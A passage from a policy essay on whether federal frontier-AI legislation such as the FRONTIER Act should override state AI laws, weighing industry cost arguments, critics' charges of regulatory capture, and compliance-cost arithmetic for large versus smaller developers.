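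The case for overriding state AI laws is mainly about cost. CCIA's chief economist estimated that an override would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue, which depends on CCIA's own assumption that companies would adopt AI faster. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, Londono (2026) makes the same case without an estimate, arguing that conflicting rules for earlier digital technologies were costly and confusing.

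CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, said at a December debate that some state laws require companies to check users' ages, while others restrict the personal information they could use to do it (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). This conflict is a real difficulty, but the FRONTIER Act would not solve it, because the bill preserves state protections for minors. Schruers also said that inconsistent rules burden small businesses most. The bill would do little about that either, since it concerns a handful of very large developers.

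Butler answered that Congress could get consistency by matching the strongest state protections. Fiefia would leave fraud, deepfakes and children's safety to the states and have Congress handle the catastrophic risks that cross state lines. Congress could then pass a frontier AI law without changing anyone's protection from scams. The FRONTIER Act already comes fairly close to this division.

No frontier AI law has yet overridden a state protection against another harm, so these laws have not crowded out legal authority over other problems. Still, this form of distraction has the clearest mechanism, because the provision overriding state law would appear in the text of a bill, and legislators could remove it.

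### Whether large developers want these laws for themselves

Overriding state laws is also the part of these bills that would most obviously benefit the industry. Critics therefore also accuse large developers of warning about catastrophe because they want rules that suit them. In Mother Jones' *OpenAI hacking fiasco exposes "deeply insufficient" system to protect the public* (2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, said that talk of very advanced capabilities gets companies "airtime with decision-makers". In September OpenAI called for mandatory national rules and dropped its opposition to four California bills. AI Central's *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?*, a newsletter essay, argues that the companies whose engineering caused the alarm are now writing the response to it, and that they can afford audits and compliance departments more easily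 than their rivals can.

Hiltzik makes a related charge in the Los Angeles Times' *Of course the government should regulate AI*, comparing AI companies with Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency executive who asked Congress in 2022 to put his industry under an underfunded regulator. OpenAI wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to have the main role, but Hiltzik doubts that the center would be independent. He agrees with Lina Khan, a former head of the FTC, that officials should start by enforcing existing law. The chief executive of Hugging Face agrees too and thinks existing cyber laws are probably enough, according to Bolt (2026) in *Even After an AI Cyberattack*. His company was the victim of the cyberattack, but it also has a commercial interest in developers being free to publish their models.

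The complaint about costs is partly right. Suppose audits and paperwork cost a developer $10 million a year. The smallest company in the FRONTIER Act's lower tier, which has spent $1 billion on AI over three years, would pay about 3% of its annual AI spending, while a company that had spent ten times as much would pay 0.3%. But 3% is unlikely to drive the smaller company out of business, and a start-up below the threshold would pay nothing. Mowshowitz also says that in practice the bill restricts closed models and leaves open-weight ones alone. If so, it would help some of the large developers' competitors.

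The industry is also divided over these laws. NetChoice, another trade group, attacked the June draft's audits as a danger to trade secrets, while the leaders of two labor unions called the same draft "a giveaway to the AI industry". Amodei would let states go beyond federal law and would keep companies liable in court. It would be odd for someone who wanted only protection to ask for this, but he could have other reasons. For example, he may believe that strict rules are coming anyway and that Anthropic will cope with them better than its competitors.

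A company's motives are a reason to read its proposals closely, but we can't infer a law's effects from them. Optometrists supported Oklahoma's eyewear law because it sent them customers, which left open whether it also protected anyone's eyes. Anthropic might gain from mandatory audits that also make a catastrophe less likely. If the audits reduced competition, the resulting higher prices would count against the law, as would the loss of any state protections it removed. Legislators who suspect that companies mainly want to override state laws can propose the audits without the override and see which companies still support the bill.
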